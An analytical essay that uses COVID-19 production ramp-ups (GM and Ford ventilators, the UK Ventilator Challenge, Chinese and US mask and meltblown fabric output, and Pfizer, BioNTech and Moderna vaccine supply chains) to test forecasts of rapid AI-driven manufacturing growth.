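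The Kokomo case also leaves out most of what retooling a car factory would involve. GM filled its existing building with new workstations and test stands and didn't use a car production line. This is good evidence that a car company can assemble an unfamiliar product quickly, but almost no evidence that car-making machinery can produce one. The closest thing to retooling happened at suppliers such as Twin City, which already knew how to cast pistons. We therefore can't use Kokomo to judge whether converted car factories would keep half of their capacity, as Todd assumes.

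On 30 March, Ford and GE Healthcare announced that they would build 50,000 basic ventilators at a car components plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, using a simple design that GE had licensed. The government paid $336 million for them, or about $6,700 each, compared with about $16,300 for one of GM's. The contract set a deadline of 13 July. WFYI's *GM, Ford Complete US Contracts To Build Breathing Machines* (2020) reported on 1 September, seven weeks after Ford's deadline, that both companies had finished. The simpler design allowed a larger order, but Ford didn't complete its order any sooner. Ford's plant then returned to making car parts, while Ventec took over GM's Kokomo plant, according to Medical Xpress' *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020).

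### The UK Ventilator Challenge

The British government supported new and existing ventilator designs at the same time, so the two can be compared. The programme began in mid-March 2020, when the government asked industry for help. Webster lists 17 designs that entered the programme. Nine were existing machines or adaptations of them, and eight were new. The government eventually bought four models, all of them existing machines or adaptations, and the British regulator approved all four for emergency use.

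| Machine | Starting point | Units bought |
|---|---|---|
| Penlon Prima ES02 | Modules from an anaesthesia machine | 11,662 |
| Smiths ParaPac | A ventilator already used in ambulances | 1,492 |
| Breas Nippy 4+ and Vivo 65 | One model just launched, one established | 2,000 |
| Eight new designs | | 0 |

About three quarters of the 15,154 machines were thus an adapted product, and the rest were models their makers already had. Derek Hill, a professor who advised some of the teams without pay, told the Science Media Centre that he wasn't surprised. He said the designers of the new machines were talented but had no experience with ventilators.

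The four-to-nothing comparison is somewhat unfair to the new designs, though. Doctors learned that patients might need a ventilator for weeks, and on 10 April the regulator substantially changed its specification, so several of the simpler machines no longer qualified. Forecasts of demand were also falling. In May, officials recommended stopping the last five new designs, partly because the existing models already seemed likely to meet the target.

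In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Gareth Rhys Williams, the British government's chief commercial officer, defended the new designs to MPs. He said that teams had developed five credible machines from scratch in eight weeks, and that Draeger, the European market leader, had told him this takes five and a half years. A credible prototype is much less than a finished product, but the time saved is still very large. Rhys Williams also thought that the new machines would have been easier to mass-produce than Penlon's, because their designers had planned for large volumes. This was never tested, because no factory made them in quantity.

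Starting from an existing product did not guarantee success either. Officials were minutes from ordering the assembly of 15,000 machines from a small manufacturer in the west of England when the design failed its final test. It was not powerful enough to inflate a stiff, mucus-filled lung.

Penlon's machine succeeded, but the project "could have easily fallen over", Rhys Williams said. Webster says the firm normally made 40 to 50 machines a month, though Williams told MPs it was 50 a week. A consortium that included Ford, Siemens and McLaren raised this to 400 a day. Part of the design was 15 years old, so suppliers had to restart old production lines in the United States and Mexico. A delivery of 8,000 screens from China was completely faulty. The consortium once stopped production for two days to fix about a hundred quality problems.

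Almost all of these machines came too late for the first wave. British use of ventilators peaked on 14 April at about 4,000, well below the roughly 7,400 that hospitals had at the start. On 22 April, officials were still preparing to manufacture the Penlon and Smiths models, and they didn't place the first Smiths order until 29 May. The government had first asked for 30,000 machines in two weeks. It later aimed for a total stock of 30,000 by the end of June and reached that a few weeks late.

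Only 450 of the programme's machines, about 3 per cent, had gone to the National Health Service by 16 September, according to BloombergQuint's *U.K. Ventilators Cost 569 Million Pounds. Most Are in Storage*. In October, an official told MPs that central stores held about 20,000 ventilators, including those bought abroad. These machines went unused mainly because the early forecasts were wrong and doctors found that many patients did well with gentler treatments. If the forecasts had been right, hospitals would have run out of ventilators weeks before the new machines arrived.

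Some of the delay came from the government rather than from factories. WiredGov's *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response* (2020) reports that the committee concluded the government had no plan for obtaining more critical care equipment and lost a month before acting. GM took about a month to go from its first phone call to its first delivery.

American machines also arrived late. GM planned to deliver only 2 per cent of its order in April. A few of those early machines clearly mattered, since one Chicago hospital was running out of ventilators when its delivery came. Most of the rest went into the national stockpile over the summer.

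### Why 700 parts are hard to collect

A product with many parts is easily delayed even if its suppliers are very reliable. Suppose that a ventilator has 700 parts and that each has a 99.9 per cent chance of arriving on time, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all of them arrive on time is 0.999 multiplied by itself 700 times:

0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

The factory can therefore start on time in only about half of cases, even though fewer than one part is late on average. If each part has a 99 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance of a complete set falls below one in a thousand. If each has a 99.99 per cent chance, it rises to 93 per cent.

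In practice, parts don't arrive independently. If one supplier makes ten of them, a fire at its factory delays all ten. Suppose 70 suppliers each send ten parts in a single shipment, and each shipment has a 99.9 per cent chance of being on time. The chance of a complete set is then 93 per cent instead of 50, although a late shipment leaves the factory short of ten parts. A lockdown or a shortage of cargo flights can delay hundreds of parts at once.

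Some parts are also much harder to get than others. If 695 are certain to arrive and the other five have an 80 per cent chance each, the factory gets a complete set only about a third of the time. The ventilator programmes were closer to this case. Webster recalls that in late April the supply of touch screens threatened to limit Penlon's output. McKinsey's *How a manufacturing moonshot was made*, an account of a project the consultancy worked on, describes a "red list" kept by the medical firm Vyaire of suppliers whose deliveries would hold back its target rate. The list had dozens of entries at first.

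A short list of scarce parts is easier to manage than 700 independent risks, because skilled people can concentrate on it. When the pandemic closed a Honeywell factory in Mexico that made a part for one of the British machines, Ford used its influence as a major customer to get it reopened. McLaren redesigned parts that nobody could buy, sometimes so that they could be 3D-printed. Consultants combined the parts lists of all the British designs, so that two projects wouldn't each have 699 parts and compete for the last one. The calculation therefore understates what a determined manufacturer can do, but it does explain why the remaining delays so often came down to one or two items.

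### Wartime conversions and existing producers

Economists were already sceptical of the car makers' ventilator plans during the first wave. VoxEU's *Ramping up ventilator production* cited the Second World War, when converting to military production took about 18 months in most American industries. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in March 1941 and promised 500 aircraft a month from April 1942. Ford eventually reached that rate, but the delay was, if anything, longer than the government had feared. General Motors and the car maker Nash had similar experiences with aircraft.

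While Ford was preparing to build bombers, established manufacturers built over 11,000 of them, more than Ford made in the entire war. These manufacturers roughly doubled their workforce and almost tripled their floor space in 1942. A VoxEU article concluded that governments that need a product quickly should give money and materials to firms that already make it.

Willow Run shows what happens when an experienced mass producer takes on an unfamiliar product, although it isn't quite a factory conversion because Ford put up a new building. A bomber had nearly half a million parts and a ventilator has fewer than a thousand, which probably explains much of why Ford took years in the 1940s and GM took months in 2020. A humanoid robot is presumably closer to the ventilator in number of parts, at least if the factory buys the gearboxes and motors ready-made.

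VoxEU's advice also proved fairly sound in 2020. Zoll, an existing ventilator maker, had begun a 25-fold increase in output by 26 March, before the military activated its emergency contract. Vyaire's usual lines made five to seven ventilators a day. According to McKinsey, extra shifts and better use of its Californian plant tripled output. Vyaire then fitted out a building in Kansas, staffed it with furloughed workers from the aircraft manufacturer Spirit AeroSystems, and made over 19,000 ventilators there in about 12 weeks. This project differed from GM's mainly in that the medical firm was in charge. Both combined a proven design with a borrowed workforce and an available building.

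Three leading ventilator makers told VoxEU that they could expand a lot if they had the parts, and that they were also short of testing equipment and trained staff. One of them, ResMed, asked other companies to make components instead of ventilators. GM partly did this by bringing in car suppliers that had never made ventilator parts. To the extent that these suppliers added to world production of parts, GM's project did more than move scarce parts from one ventilator maker to another.

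Later research suggests that factories under pressure can also produce more with their existing resources. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) uses monthly records from American aircraft plants during the Second World War. The government gave more orders to plants it expected to perform well, so comparing busy plants with quiet ones would be misleading. Ilzetzki therefore used changes in military strategy, such as a decision to buy more bombers and fewer fighters, which raised demand at some plants for reasons unrelated to their efficiency.

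Productivity at the average plant rose by about a third of a per cent for every extra 1 per cent of demand. The gains over the following year were 60 to 100 per cent larger at plants that had begun the war close to full capacity. Managers there replaced nearly handmade production with production lines, sent work to outside plants and did more to keep workers from staying away or quitting. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity".

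This is a good reason not to treat a factory's capacity at the start of a boom as a fixed limit, but it supports the forecasts of fast growth less than it might seem to. If productivity supplies a third of the extra output, the other two thirds must come from more workers, more equipment or longer hours. Outsourcing works only if other factories have spare capacity. These plants were also getting better at making products they already made, whereas a converted factory first has to make a new product that works.

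### What a robot factory would share with these cases

The ventilator programmes support a narrower version of the premise. A large manufacturer can set up final assembly of an unfamiliar product in one to three months if it has a tested design, an available building and suppliers with spare capacity. Denain and Rivière allow six to ten months for converting an American assembly plant, which may be too pessimistic under those conditions. *AI 2027* allows about the same time for its conversions, so the time to set up assembly does not look like the weakest part of its schedule.

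A robot factory could copy much of GM's approach, because people can assemble humanoids, like ventilators, from bought-in parts and test them one by one. A car company could take a design from an existing robot maker, as GM did from Ventec, and fit out an empty plant with workstations. It would probably need many test stands, and might wait longer for them than GM did if it had no priority over other buyers. Robots that had never worked outside a laboratory would be a worse starting point, since requirements can easily change before production begins, as they did for the eight new British ventilators.

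The suppliers' spare capacity would be harder to reproduce. Some of the firms on which Vyaire relied had lost other business in the pandemic, and the aircraft industry had sent workers home. A robot boom would not coincide with such a slump unless car production fell to make way for it. Robot production would also have to be far larger. Ford and GM together made 80,000 ventilators, which added very little to the work of the American car industry's suppliers. Even if a robot were as quick to assemble as a ventilator, making a million robots a month would require a hundred plants, each producing the 10,000 a month that GM hoped for in Kokomo.

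By Denain and Rivière's figures, a plant making 10,000 humanoids a month would need about a quarter of the planetary gearboxes the world now makes. Four such plants could use nearly all of them, and a fifth would add few robots until gearbox makers had installed more machines.

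## Tooling: masks and the machines that make their filter fabric

GM's ventilator project needed little production machinery. Masks are much simpler than ventilators, but factories make them by the million on automatic machines. Their filter fabric comes from another type of machine, which few firms know how to build. When demand jumped in early 2020, thousands of Chinese companies started making masks within weeks, and many then struggled to get filter fabric.

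Most output figures for masks cover two products. A surgical mask fits loosely and mainly stops the wearer from infecting others. An N95 respirator fits tightly and filters 95 per cent of airborne particles. N95s are harder to make, so a country can greatly increase its mask output while its hospitals still lack the kind they need most.

### How factories make a filtering mask

DW's *How mask filter fleece is made* (2020) describes the process at Reicofil, a German company and leading maker of the machinery. The machine melts polypropylene, a common plastic, until it is about as runny as honey and pushes it through a die, a metal block with a row of tiny nozzles. Air at about 250°C hits the threads from both sides and stretches them until they are half a micrometre thick. They land on a moving belt while still sticky and form a tangled web called meltblown fabric.

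The gaps in this web are about a hundred times as wide as the coronavirus, so without a charge it would be a poor filter. Electrodes at 30,000 volts charge the fabric so that it attracts passing droplets. Technicians have to keep testing samples for how easily air gets through and how many particles the fabric catches, because the process can easily drift.

A second machine turns the fabric into masks. It puts the meltblown between layers of a stronger fabric, shapes and cuts them, welds the edges, and attaches a nose strip and ear loops or straps.

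An N95 needs much more filter fabric than a surgical mask. Zheng (2020), in *Sinopec sets up production lines for protective mask materials*, reports that two new lines in Beijing could make six tonnes of fabric a day, enough for 6 million surgical masks, or four tonnes, enough for 1.2 million N95s, a fifth as many. That is one gram per surgical mask and more than three per N95.

### China's output in early 2020

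China made about half of the world's masks before the pandemic. *Flow of masks links united global fight against COVID-19* (Zhao, 2020) gives its capacity at that time. A government white paper on China Daily's website gives medical mask output in early February and at the end of April. Official figures for dates in between appeared in Yicai Global's *China N95 Mask, Protective Clothing Production Has Surged, NDRC Says* and in two 2020 Xinhua articles, *China's daily mask output exceeds 70 million units* and *China's daily mask output exceeds 110m units*. The table shows masks per day.

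| Date | All masks | Medical N95s | Other medical masks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outbreak (capacity) | over 20 million | 600,000 | 2.2 million surgical | Zhao |
| Early February | | 130,000 | 5.9 million | China Daily |
| 22 February | | 919,000 | | Yicai Global |
| 25 February | 76 million | | about 30 million, including N95s | Xinhua |
| 29 February | 116 million | 1.7 million | | Xinhua |
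| End of April | | over 5 million | 200 million | China Daily |

Output of medical N95s rose about 38-fold in three months, and output of other medical masks about 34-fold. Part of this was recovery, because many factories had closed for the New Year holiday and had trouble reopening. Measured against capacity before the outbreak, N95 output rose about eightfold, which is still a doubling roughly every month.

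(An official quoted in Xinhua's *Mask production in China resumes 60% capacity* (2020) put N95 output on 2 February at 600,000 a day. That was probably the capacity figure. The 919,000 made on 22 February was nearly nine times the output on 1 February, which fits the white paper's number much better.)

### BYD builds its own mask machines

BYD, a car maker in Shenzhen that also assembles smartphones, couldn't buy mask machines fast enough, so it built them. Shenzhen Government Online reports that the company took three days to design its mask, seven to put the machines together and ten to produce the first batch. Counted from the decision, it took longer, about three weeks. BYD joined the effort in late January and had a line by 8 February, according to China Daily (2020), and the first masks came off it on 17 February, according to Asia Times. That is still very fast, since one machine normally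 takes 40 days to make.

BYD had unusual resources. It put more than 3,000 engineers on the project, and its dust-free smartphone workshops suited mask production. A mask production line needs about 1,300 parts, such as gears, chains and rollers, and BYD made 90 per cent of them itself. It had 100 lines within a month, each able to make 50,000 masks a day.

BYD could make 5 million masks a day by mid-March. Song's *EV maker BYD’s daily output of face masks reaches 10 million units* reports 10 million a day about two weeks later. OMRON, an automation company that worked with BYD, puts BYD's capacity at over 50 million a day by mid-May and eventually at 100 million, from 1,800 lines. Most of these must have been ordinary masks, because all of China made only a little over 5 million medical N95s a day at the end of April.

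BYD's capacity rose by 45 million masks a day in the roughly nine weeks between mid-March and mid-May. At 50,000 masks per line, that is about 14 new lines every day. China Daily had reported in March that the company was building about a dozen machines a day, so the pace of construction seems to have hardly changed. Its mask capacity therefore grew roughly linearly. Capacity doubled in two weeks in March, but at the same pace of construction, going from 50 to 100 million masks a day would take ten weeks.

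### Why the filter fabric fell behind

Firms with far fewer resources than BYD also started quickly. KPBS's *COVID-19 Has Caused A Shortage Of Face Masks* (2020) describes a pharmaceutical group that filled a sterile room with second-hand machines and was making 10,000 N95s a day within 11 days. An underwear factory needed eight days to start making 3,000 masks a day. McIntyre (2020) reported that volunteers in Germany formed groups to sew masks by hand and within two weeks were asking Reicofil for fabric.

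Far fewer companies went into making filter fabric than into making masks. Xinhua Silk Road counted 38,151 Chinese firms in masks and related products by 12 March, and 347 in meltblown fabric. Cost explains much of the difference. A mask machine sold for 100,000 to 200,000 yuan before the outbreak, according to Global Voices' *While industry booms, China's ‘mask diplomacy’ stumbles on quality concerns* (2020), while a good meltblown line cost about 10 million yuan.

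A rough calculation suggests that meltblown fabric ran short in China around late February 2020. KPBS reports that China made nearly 3 million tonnes of nonwoven fabric a year, of which less than 1 per cent was meltblown. That is at most about 80 tonnes a day, enough for 80 million surgical masks if none had gone to other uses. Mask output reached 76 million on 25 February. The next day, *Core Medical Mask Material Price Rises 11-Fold in China During Covid-19* (Liao, 2020) reported that the price of meltblown had risen from 18,000 yuan a tonne to over 200,000. The close match in timing is partly luck, since some masks contain no meltblown and some meltblown is unsuitable for masks. But existing fabric production could probably support a large increase in mask output for a few weeks and not much longer.

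The price of the fabric kept rising, from 500,000 yuan a tonne in early March (Beijing Review, 2020) to over 700,000 later (Yicai Global, *Sinopec opens last of 16 production lines to make materials for masks*). A surgical mask uses one gram, so the cost of its filter had by then risen from about 0.02 yuan to 0.70 yuan, or ten US cents. Buyers clearly wanted the fabric badly, so weak demand can't explain the shortage.

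A lack of plastic cannot explain the shortage either. Argus' *PP still weak despite increased Chinese mask output* reported that demand for ordinary polypropylene remained weak. The special grade used for meltblown fabric did become scarce, but Argus' *China's melt-blown PP prices fall on lower mask demand* (2020) reported that its price fell from 80,000 yuan a tonne in early April to 20,000 two months later.

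The United States had plenty of meltblown machinery, but most of it was the wrong kind for making N95 fabric. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) counted 85 American lines in 2019, with 41 per cent of the world's capacity. They made material for insulation, absorbent products and many types of filter. N95 fabric used less than 0.5 per cent of their capacity.

Converting these lines was difficult. Fastmarkets' *Face masks* explains that many needed new dies, new dosing units and equipment to charge the fabric, and that companies that made the changes struggled to get the quality right. Buying a new machine was often simpler, even with a very long lead time. This counts against the premise that existing factories can switch products within months, especially because the old and new products were nearly the same material.

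### The wait for meltblown lines and their dies

Only five or six companies in the world made meltblown machines, according to the head of the American trade association in CBS News' *N95 mask shortage comes down to this key material*, and delivery normally took nine to twelve months. Reicofil, which makes these machines, told KPBS that it needed five to six months to make a meltblown line. It was receiving more than four dozen requests a day for lines and fabric, and turned nearly all of them down. A few days later it cut its delivery time to three and a half months, according to Nonwovens Industry's *Reicofil shortens meltblown line supply to 3.5 months* (2020). The first customer to benefit could expect to start production in August.

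The die is one of the hardest parts to make. If its nozzles or the air around them vary across the width of the machine, so does the fabric. KPBS reports that Hills, a Florida company, is one of a handful in the world that can make the hand-drilled tips. Meetyou Carbide, a tool maker, says that a high-end die takes several months to machine and that the main suppliers are in Japan and Germany. Other components seem to have been easier to get. Thomasnet's *Melt Delivery Equipment from Nordson Helps Meet Urgent Need for Nonwoven Sheet* (2020) reports that Nordson, which makes the pumps for molten plastic, was shipping large quantities to German and Chinese machine builders.

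Some Chinese lines arrived much sooner than these lead times suggest. The state oil company Sinopec ordered 12 from Shaoyang Textile Machinery on 25 February, and the first was running on 29 March, according to Textile World's *Sinopec Yizheng Chemical Fibre Co. (YCFC) Launches Its First Meltblown Nonwoven Production* (2020). Shaoyang had already made 300 pieces of such equipment. The last line started on 9 May, so Shaoyang delivered one about every four days after the first.

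Sinopec also opened a plant with two lines in Beijing, which it built in 12 days, according to Textile World's *Sinopec Opens Meltblown Line For Medical Products* (2020). The 12 days probably cover installing the machines but not making them, since a Chinese firm that assembles such lines told KPBS it needed six months to make the machines and another month to put them together. CCR's *Sinopec Yanshan Starts up 1st Melt-Blown Fabric Production Line* (2020) reports that the plant had made 205.5 tonnes of fabric by 11 April. That is almost exactly the planned six tonnes a day over the five weeks since it opened, so commissioning can't have taken long. The fabric went into about 200 million masks, or about one gram per mask, which suggests they were surgical masks rather than N95s.

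Buyers who couldn't wait several months for a good meltblown machine could get a cheap one within a month. The cheap machines cost under a million yuan, a tenth of the price of good ones, according to Caixin's *Shoddy Machinery for Making Key Face Mask Component Emerges in Eastern China* (2020). Many were substandard because of their core components, which makers of better machines usually imported. In mid-April the city of Yangzhong ordered all its meltblown factories to stop until they could show that their fabric met the standards. *Action taken against low-quality fabric in face masks* (Cang, 2020) quotes a nearby mask maker who had stopped work for five days for lack of fabric, but was more worried about quality than price.

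| Machine | Usual time | Time in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask machine, China | 40 days | 7 days for BYD's first |
| Mask machine imported to the United States | | 3 to 6 months' backlog in March |
| Meltblown line, Reicofil | 5 to 6 months | 3.5 months for orders from March |
| Meltblown line, Shaoyang | | about 1 month for the first |
| Cheap Chinese meltblown machine | | under 1 month, often substandard |

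New lines varied just as much in how long they took to reach acceptable filtration. Tang (2020), in *China Mask Material Maker Yanjan Hits Price Limit on Orders*, reports that fabric from one company's new plant had met China's medical standards by 7 April. But American industry sources told USITC that most of China's new meltblown was not good enough for N95s, and in October they still described a severe shortage in the United States.

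China's fabric production must nevertheless have grown a lot. By the figures above, the medical masks China made each day at the end of April needed about 215 tonnes of meltblown, nearly three times the most the country could have made in a day before the outbreak, though some masks may have contained less than they should have. Sinopec's 16 lines together could make only 37 tonnes a day, so most of the increase came from other firms.

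The shortage in China ended abruptly. In June, Dou (2020) reported in *China's Face Mask Fabric, Machinery Prices Slump Amid Supply Glut* that the price of fabric with a filtration rate below 80 per cent had fallen from at least 400,000 yuan a tonne to less than 10,000. The price of mask machines had dropped from a million yuan to 200,000.

### N95 output in the United States

American output grew more slowly. *One Year Later* (Stubblefield, 2021) reports a rise from 20 million N95s a month in 2019 to 150 million by the end of 2020, though USITC estimates 30 million for 2019. Michigan Public (2020) gives White House figures for March, and Bangkok Post's *3M CEO on N95 masks* gives a total for early April. 3M (2020), the largest producer, announced its output in May, and Star Tribune's *3M says it's on track with N95 production goals* covers March and July.

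| Month | 3M's US plants | All US producers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, monthly | 22 million (capacity) | 20 to 30 million |
| March 2020 | 35 million | about 40 million |
| April 2020 | | about 50 million |
| May 2020 | 35 million | |
| June 2020 | 50 million | |
| July 2020 | over 50 million | |
| September 2020 | | at least 110 million |
| December 2020 | 95 million | 150 million |

3M raised its output quickly at first because it had idle capacity. Output then stayed at 35 million masks a month from March to May 2020, before rising to 50 million in June and 95 million by the end of the year. These steps suggest that 3M was waiting for machines, and it did add four new lines. In 2021 it still reported capacity of just over 95 million a month. Expansion had stopped by then because demand was falling, so the levelling-off is not strong evidence of a physical limit.

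China reached 5 million N95s a day, or 150 million a month, about eight months before the United States did, though the American figures also include N95s for industry. American factories made only about 17 million surgical masks a month in 2019, and several large producers didn't expect their new lines until 2021.

Machines were a large part of the American delay. USITC reports that it could take nine months or longer to obtain a meltblown line, mostly from Germany, and get it running. Elastic straps were also in short supply, and the only American specialist in them said a new plant would take nine to twelve months. Financial risk mattered too. Michigan Public (2020) reports that the Texan firm Prestige Ameritech bought mask machines during the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The machines took four months to build, arrived after demand had collapsed and nearly bankrupted the company. New producers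 also needed official approval for their respirators.

Experienced firms could go much faster. ISHN's *Honeywell delivers 225 million N95 and surgical masks in December* reports that Honeywell opened new American N95 operations in five weeks, when this could normally take up to nine months. Honeywell already made N95s abroad, so it knew which machines and materials it needed. (The 225 million in the headline combines both kinds of mask, so it can't be compared with the table.)

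### When a firm can make its own machines

BYD could build mask machines because the machines consist mostly of parts that a car company's workshops can already make. Other newcomers built them too. Siemens' *Schott & Meissner* describes a German machine builder that developed a new respirator machine in less than four months, and USITC mentions a company in Kentucky that started making mask machines.

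Newcomers also quickly built meltblown machines, but many of the machines made bad fabric. The die has to be far more precise than a gear or a roller, and mistakes in it are harder to notice because the fabric can look normal and fail only in a filtration test. A badly built mask machine jams or drops ear loops, so an engineer can see the fault and fix it the same day.

A firm can therefore probably make its own tooling if its existing machines are precise enough for all the important parts and it can quickly tell whether the tooling works. Otherwise it has to wait for a specialist, though the wait may be short. Shaoyang took about a month for its first line, compared with three and a half months for Reicofil. Shaoyang may have had important components in stock, and it had a state-owned customer and an official deadline. An AI system much better than people at engineering might learn to make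 good dies sooner than the workshops of eastern China did, but it would still need machine tools that could drill them.

### Did the machines multiply exponentially?

The slow item in mask production was the die, a part of the meltblown line that makes the masks' filter fabric. Someone who looked only at mask factories in early February would have seen cheap machines and short build times, and would have expected very fast growth to last longer than it did.

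Meltblown dies and lines took a long time to make, but their supply grew once firms had ordered them. USITC expected American meltblown capacity to rise by 25 million kilograms by the end of 2020, about 29 times the amount used for N95s before the pandemic. In March 2021, McIntyre (2021) wrote that dozens, perhaps hundreds, of new lines were slowly starting up around the world. The dies and lines therefore delayed mask production by about two months to a year, depending on the country, but didn't put a lasting limit on it.

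That isn't exponential growth, because mask machines don't help to build more mask machines. Existing workshops built about the same number of BYD's lines each day, and Shaoyang also seems to have delivered at a fairly steady rate. To speed up, they would have needed more machine tools and skilled workers. Masks were such a small part of the economy that making enough of them didn't require a larger machine-tool industry, so the pandemic never tested whether that industry can double its own capacity in a year, as Binder's forecast requires.

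Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a calculation that assumes new equipment takes 1.2 months, or about 36 days, to start contributing to output. Shaoyang's first line took 33 days from order to production and BYD's machines took less, so the assumption is reasonable for simple machines and for specialists who have what they need. Reicofil needed three times as long even when hurrying, and most would-be customers couldn't place an order.

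A robot boom would need both kinds of machine. Car companies could probably build much of their own assembly equipment, as BYD did for masks. Reducers have to be made much more precisely, so the machines that cut and grind their parts are likely to be more like meltblown dies. Reducer makers would also all be ordering those machines at once.

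## Materials and shared components: vaccines and computer chips

Mask makers mostly waited for machines or machine-made fabric. Vaccine makers and car companies often had working factories but ran short of materials or parts. Vaccine makers needed special ingredients and disposable equipment that suppliers had only ever made in small amounts, while car companies needed ordinary computer chips that many other industries also wanted. Within about a year, the vaccine suppliers had expanded enough for Pfizer and its partner BioNTech to make billions of doses. Chip makers took about two years to catch up with a rise in demand of less than a fifth.

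### The steps in making an mRNA vaccine

Messenger RNA (mRNA) is a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gets the body's cells to make one of the virus's proteins, which the immune system learns to recognise. No regulator had licensed an mRNA product before 2020, so nobody had made one in large quantities. The first two to be licensed came from BioNTech, a German company working with the American drug maker Pfizer, and from Moderna, an American start-up.

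Kis, Kontoravdi and colleagues (2020), in *Resources, Production Scales and Time Required for Producing RNA Vaccines*, modelled RNA vaccine production on a computer. Bacteria in a tank first make many copies of a DNA template. In a reactor, an enzyme copies the template into RNA, using four chemical building blocks and a cap for the end of the strand. Filters then remove the enzyme, the DNA and the leftovers. Bare RNA would break down in the body, so pumps force it through a mixer with lipids (fatty molecules), which enclose it in tiny particles. A sterile production line then fills and seals the vials.

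*How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021) reconstructs the supply chains of six vaccines from company announcements and press reports. The table combines the shortages the paper found with the model's critical inputs.

| Step | Inputs that were scarce or critical |
|---|---|
| DNA template | Time in the tanks, 16 days per batch at first |
| RNA synthesis | Enzymes, building blocks and caps; single-use reactor bags |
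| Purification | Filters and the units that hold them |
| Enclosure in lipids | Special lipids; mixers and pumps |
| Filling | Sterile filling lines and their pumps; glass vials |

A single-use bag is a sterile plastic liner that holds the contents of a reactor. Workers throw it away after each batch, which saves cleaning and makes it easy to switch products. But the factory needs a new bag for every batch, so a shortage of bags can stop production even when the reactor works.

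The quantities of vaccine ingredients were tiny by industrial standards. Pfizer's vaccine has 30 micrograms of RNA in each dose, so 3 billion doses contain 90 kilograms. Each dose also has about three quarters of a milligram of lipids, which adds up to a little over two tonnes for the same 3 billion doses. In the model by Kis and colleagues, one production line with a 30-litre reactor finishes a batch in two days and could make roughly 1.3 billion 30-microgram doses a year. Moderna's dose had 100 micrograms of RNA, so the same line would make less than a third as many.

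Lipid makers still had to expand a great deal, because hardly anyone had needed the special lipids before. Pfizer's supplier was Avanti, an Alabama firm owned by the British chemical company Croda. In February 2021, the German companies Merck KGaA and Evonik and the American firm AMRI joined the network within three weeks, and Pfizer announced it would also make lipids itself. Evonik delivered its first batch 71 days after signing. This was much faster than Reicofil could deliver a meltblown line, probably because Evonik could use chemical plants it already had.

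Filters and similar equipment caused more trouble. In December 2020 Pfizer was asking the US government for help with about nine specialised products, and it found ways to reuse scarce filters. The government had not foreseen this very well. It had by then put $347 million into the supply of glass vials and tubing, according to Bown and Bollyky's list of contracts, but only $31 million into bags, reactors and cell material. It added $13 million for filters the following April. The money for vials wasn't necessarily wasted, since they might have run short without it, but Bown and Bollyky think governments probably spent too little on suppliers of equipment and raw materials.

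Skilled workers became scarce too. In spring 2021, Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the bottleneck was people. The Swiss manufacturer Lonza, which made the active ingredient for Moderna's vaccine, could not find enough trained staff near its European plants.

### How Pfizer and Moderna expanded

On 17 March 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech agreed to work together, and they used factories they already had. A Pfizer plant in Missouri made the DNA, a Pfizer plant in Massachusetts and a BioNTech plant in Mainz used it to make RNA, and Pfizer plants in Kalamazoo, Michigan, and Puurs, Belgium, added the lipids and filled the vials. Breakthroughs' *Shot of a Lifetime* reports that the Kalamazoo and Puurs plants completed a successful first manufacturing run within 100 days. The two plants together bought nearly 1,600 freezers because the vaccine had to stay extremely cold.

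After a successful first run, Pfizer still could not produce at the planned rate. In November 2020 it halved its target for the year, from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because some early batches of raw materials had failed to meet its standards. Mask makers had similarly found that cheap meltblown fabric was available but unusable. In January 2021 Pfizer temporarily reduced deliveries to Europe while it modified its process to make more later.

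Moderna had no factory large enough for commercial production. It signed a ten-year agreement with Lonza on 1 May 2020 and found a lipid supplier the same month. Lonza's line in New Hampshire, which had US government funding, started large-scale production before the end of the year. Lonza's three Swiss lines were still not producing in early January 2021, although the first was nearly ready. Bown and Bollyky attribute the difference to the Swiss lines' lack of early public money.

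Pfizer and BioNTech also added plants. In September 2020 BioNTech agreed to buy a Novartis factory in Marburg, Germany, and had it running less than five months later. Building a factory from scratch was much slower. In May 2021 BioNTech announced a new mRNA factory in Singapore, which it expected to open in 2023 at the earliest.

Pfizer also increased output by changing how it used its equipment. At first, a batch took 110 days from the start of DNA production to the finished vaccine. Fierce Pharma's *Pfizer to nearly halve COVID-19 vaccine production timeline, sterile injectables VP says* reported that the company expected to cut this to 60 days, partly by shortening the DNA step from 16 days to nine or ten. The two days in the academic model cover only making the RNA and enclosing it in lipids, not DNA production, filling, transport between plants or quality tests.

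A shorter production cycle increases vaccine output only if it frees equipment at the bottleneck. Otherwise, if a factory finishes one batch a day, cutting 50 days from the cycle makes each batch available seven weeks earlier without changing the daily rate. A tank that needs 16 days per batch can make about 23 batches of DNA a year, and cutting that time to nine and a half days raises the number to 38. If DNA was the bottleneck, this change alone would have raised vaccine output by two thirds. Pfizer said in February 2021 that it had doubled output in a month, but it was also expanding its plants.

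### How fast output grew

The companies' announcements show how quickly supply grew during 2021. BioNTech (2021) had, with Pfizer, supplied more than 450 million doses by 6 May. A BioNTech announcement from about 10 June gives 700 million, and BioNTech's results for the second quarter give over a billion by 21 July. BioNTech (2022) reports deliveries of about 2.6 billion for the whole year. (Production was higher, at about 3 billion, since some doses were still in storage or on their way.)

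| Period in 2021 | Doses supplied | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 6 May | 450 million | 3.6 million |
| 7 May to 21 July | 550 million | 7.2 million |
| 22 July to 31 December | 1.6 billion | 9.8 million |

Daily supply doubled between the first two periods, whose midpoints are about 100 days apart, so the doubling time was a little over three months. Between the second and third periods, growth slowed to a rate at which supply would double in about nine months. These estimates are rough because the totals are rounded and the first total includes some doses from December 2020.

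The doubling time should not be calculated from the running total, because that total rises even if the factories make the same number of doses every day. It went from 450 million to a billion in 76 days, which would give a doubling time of 66 days. Judging by the June figure, however, supply was nearly constant at about 7 million doses a day from early May to late July.

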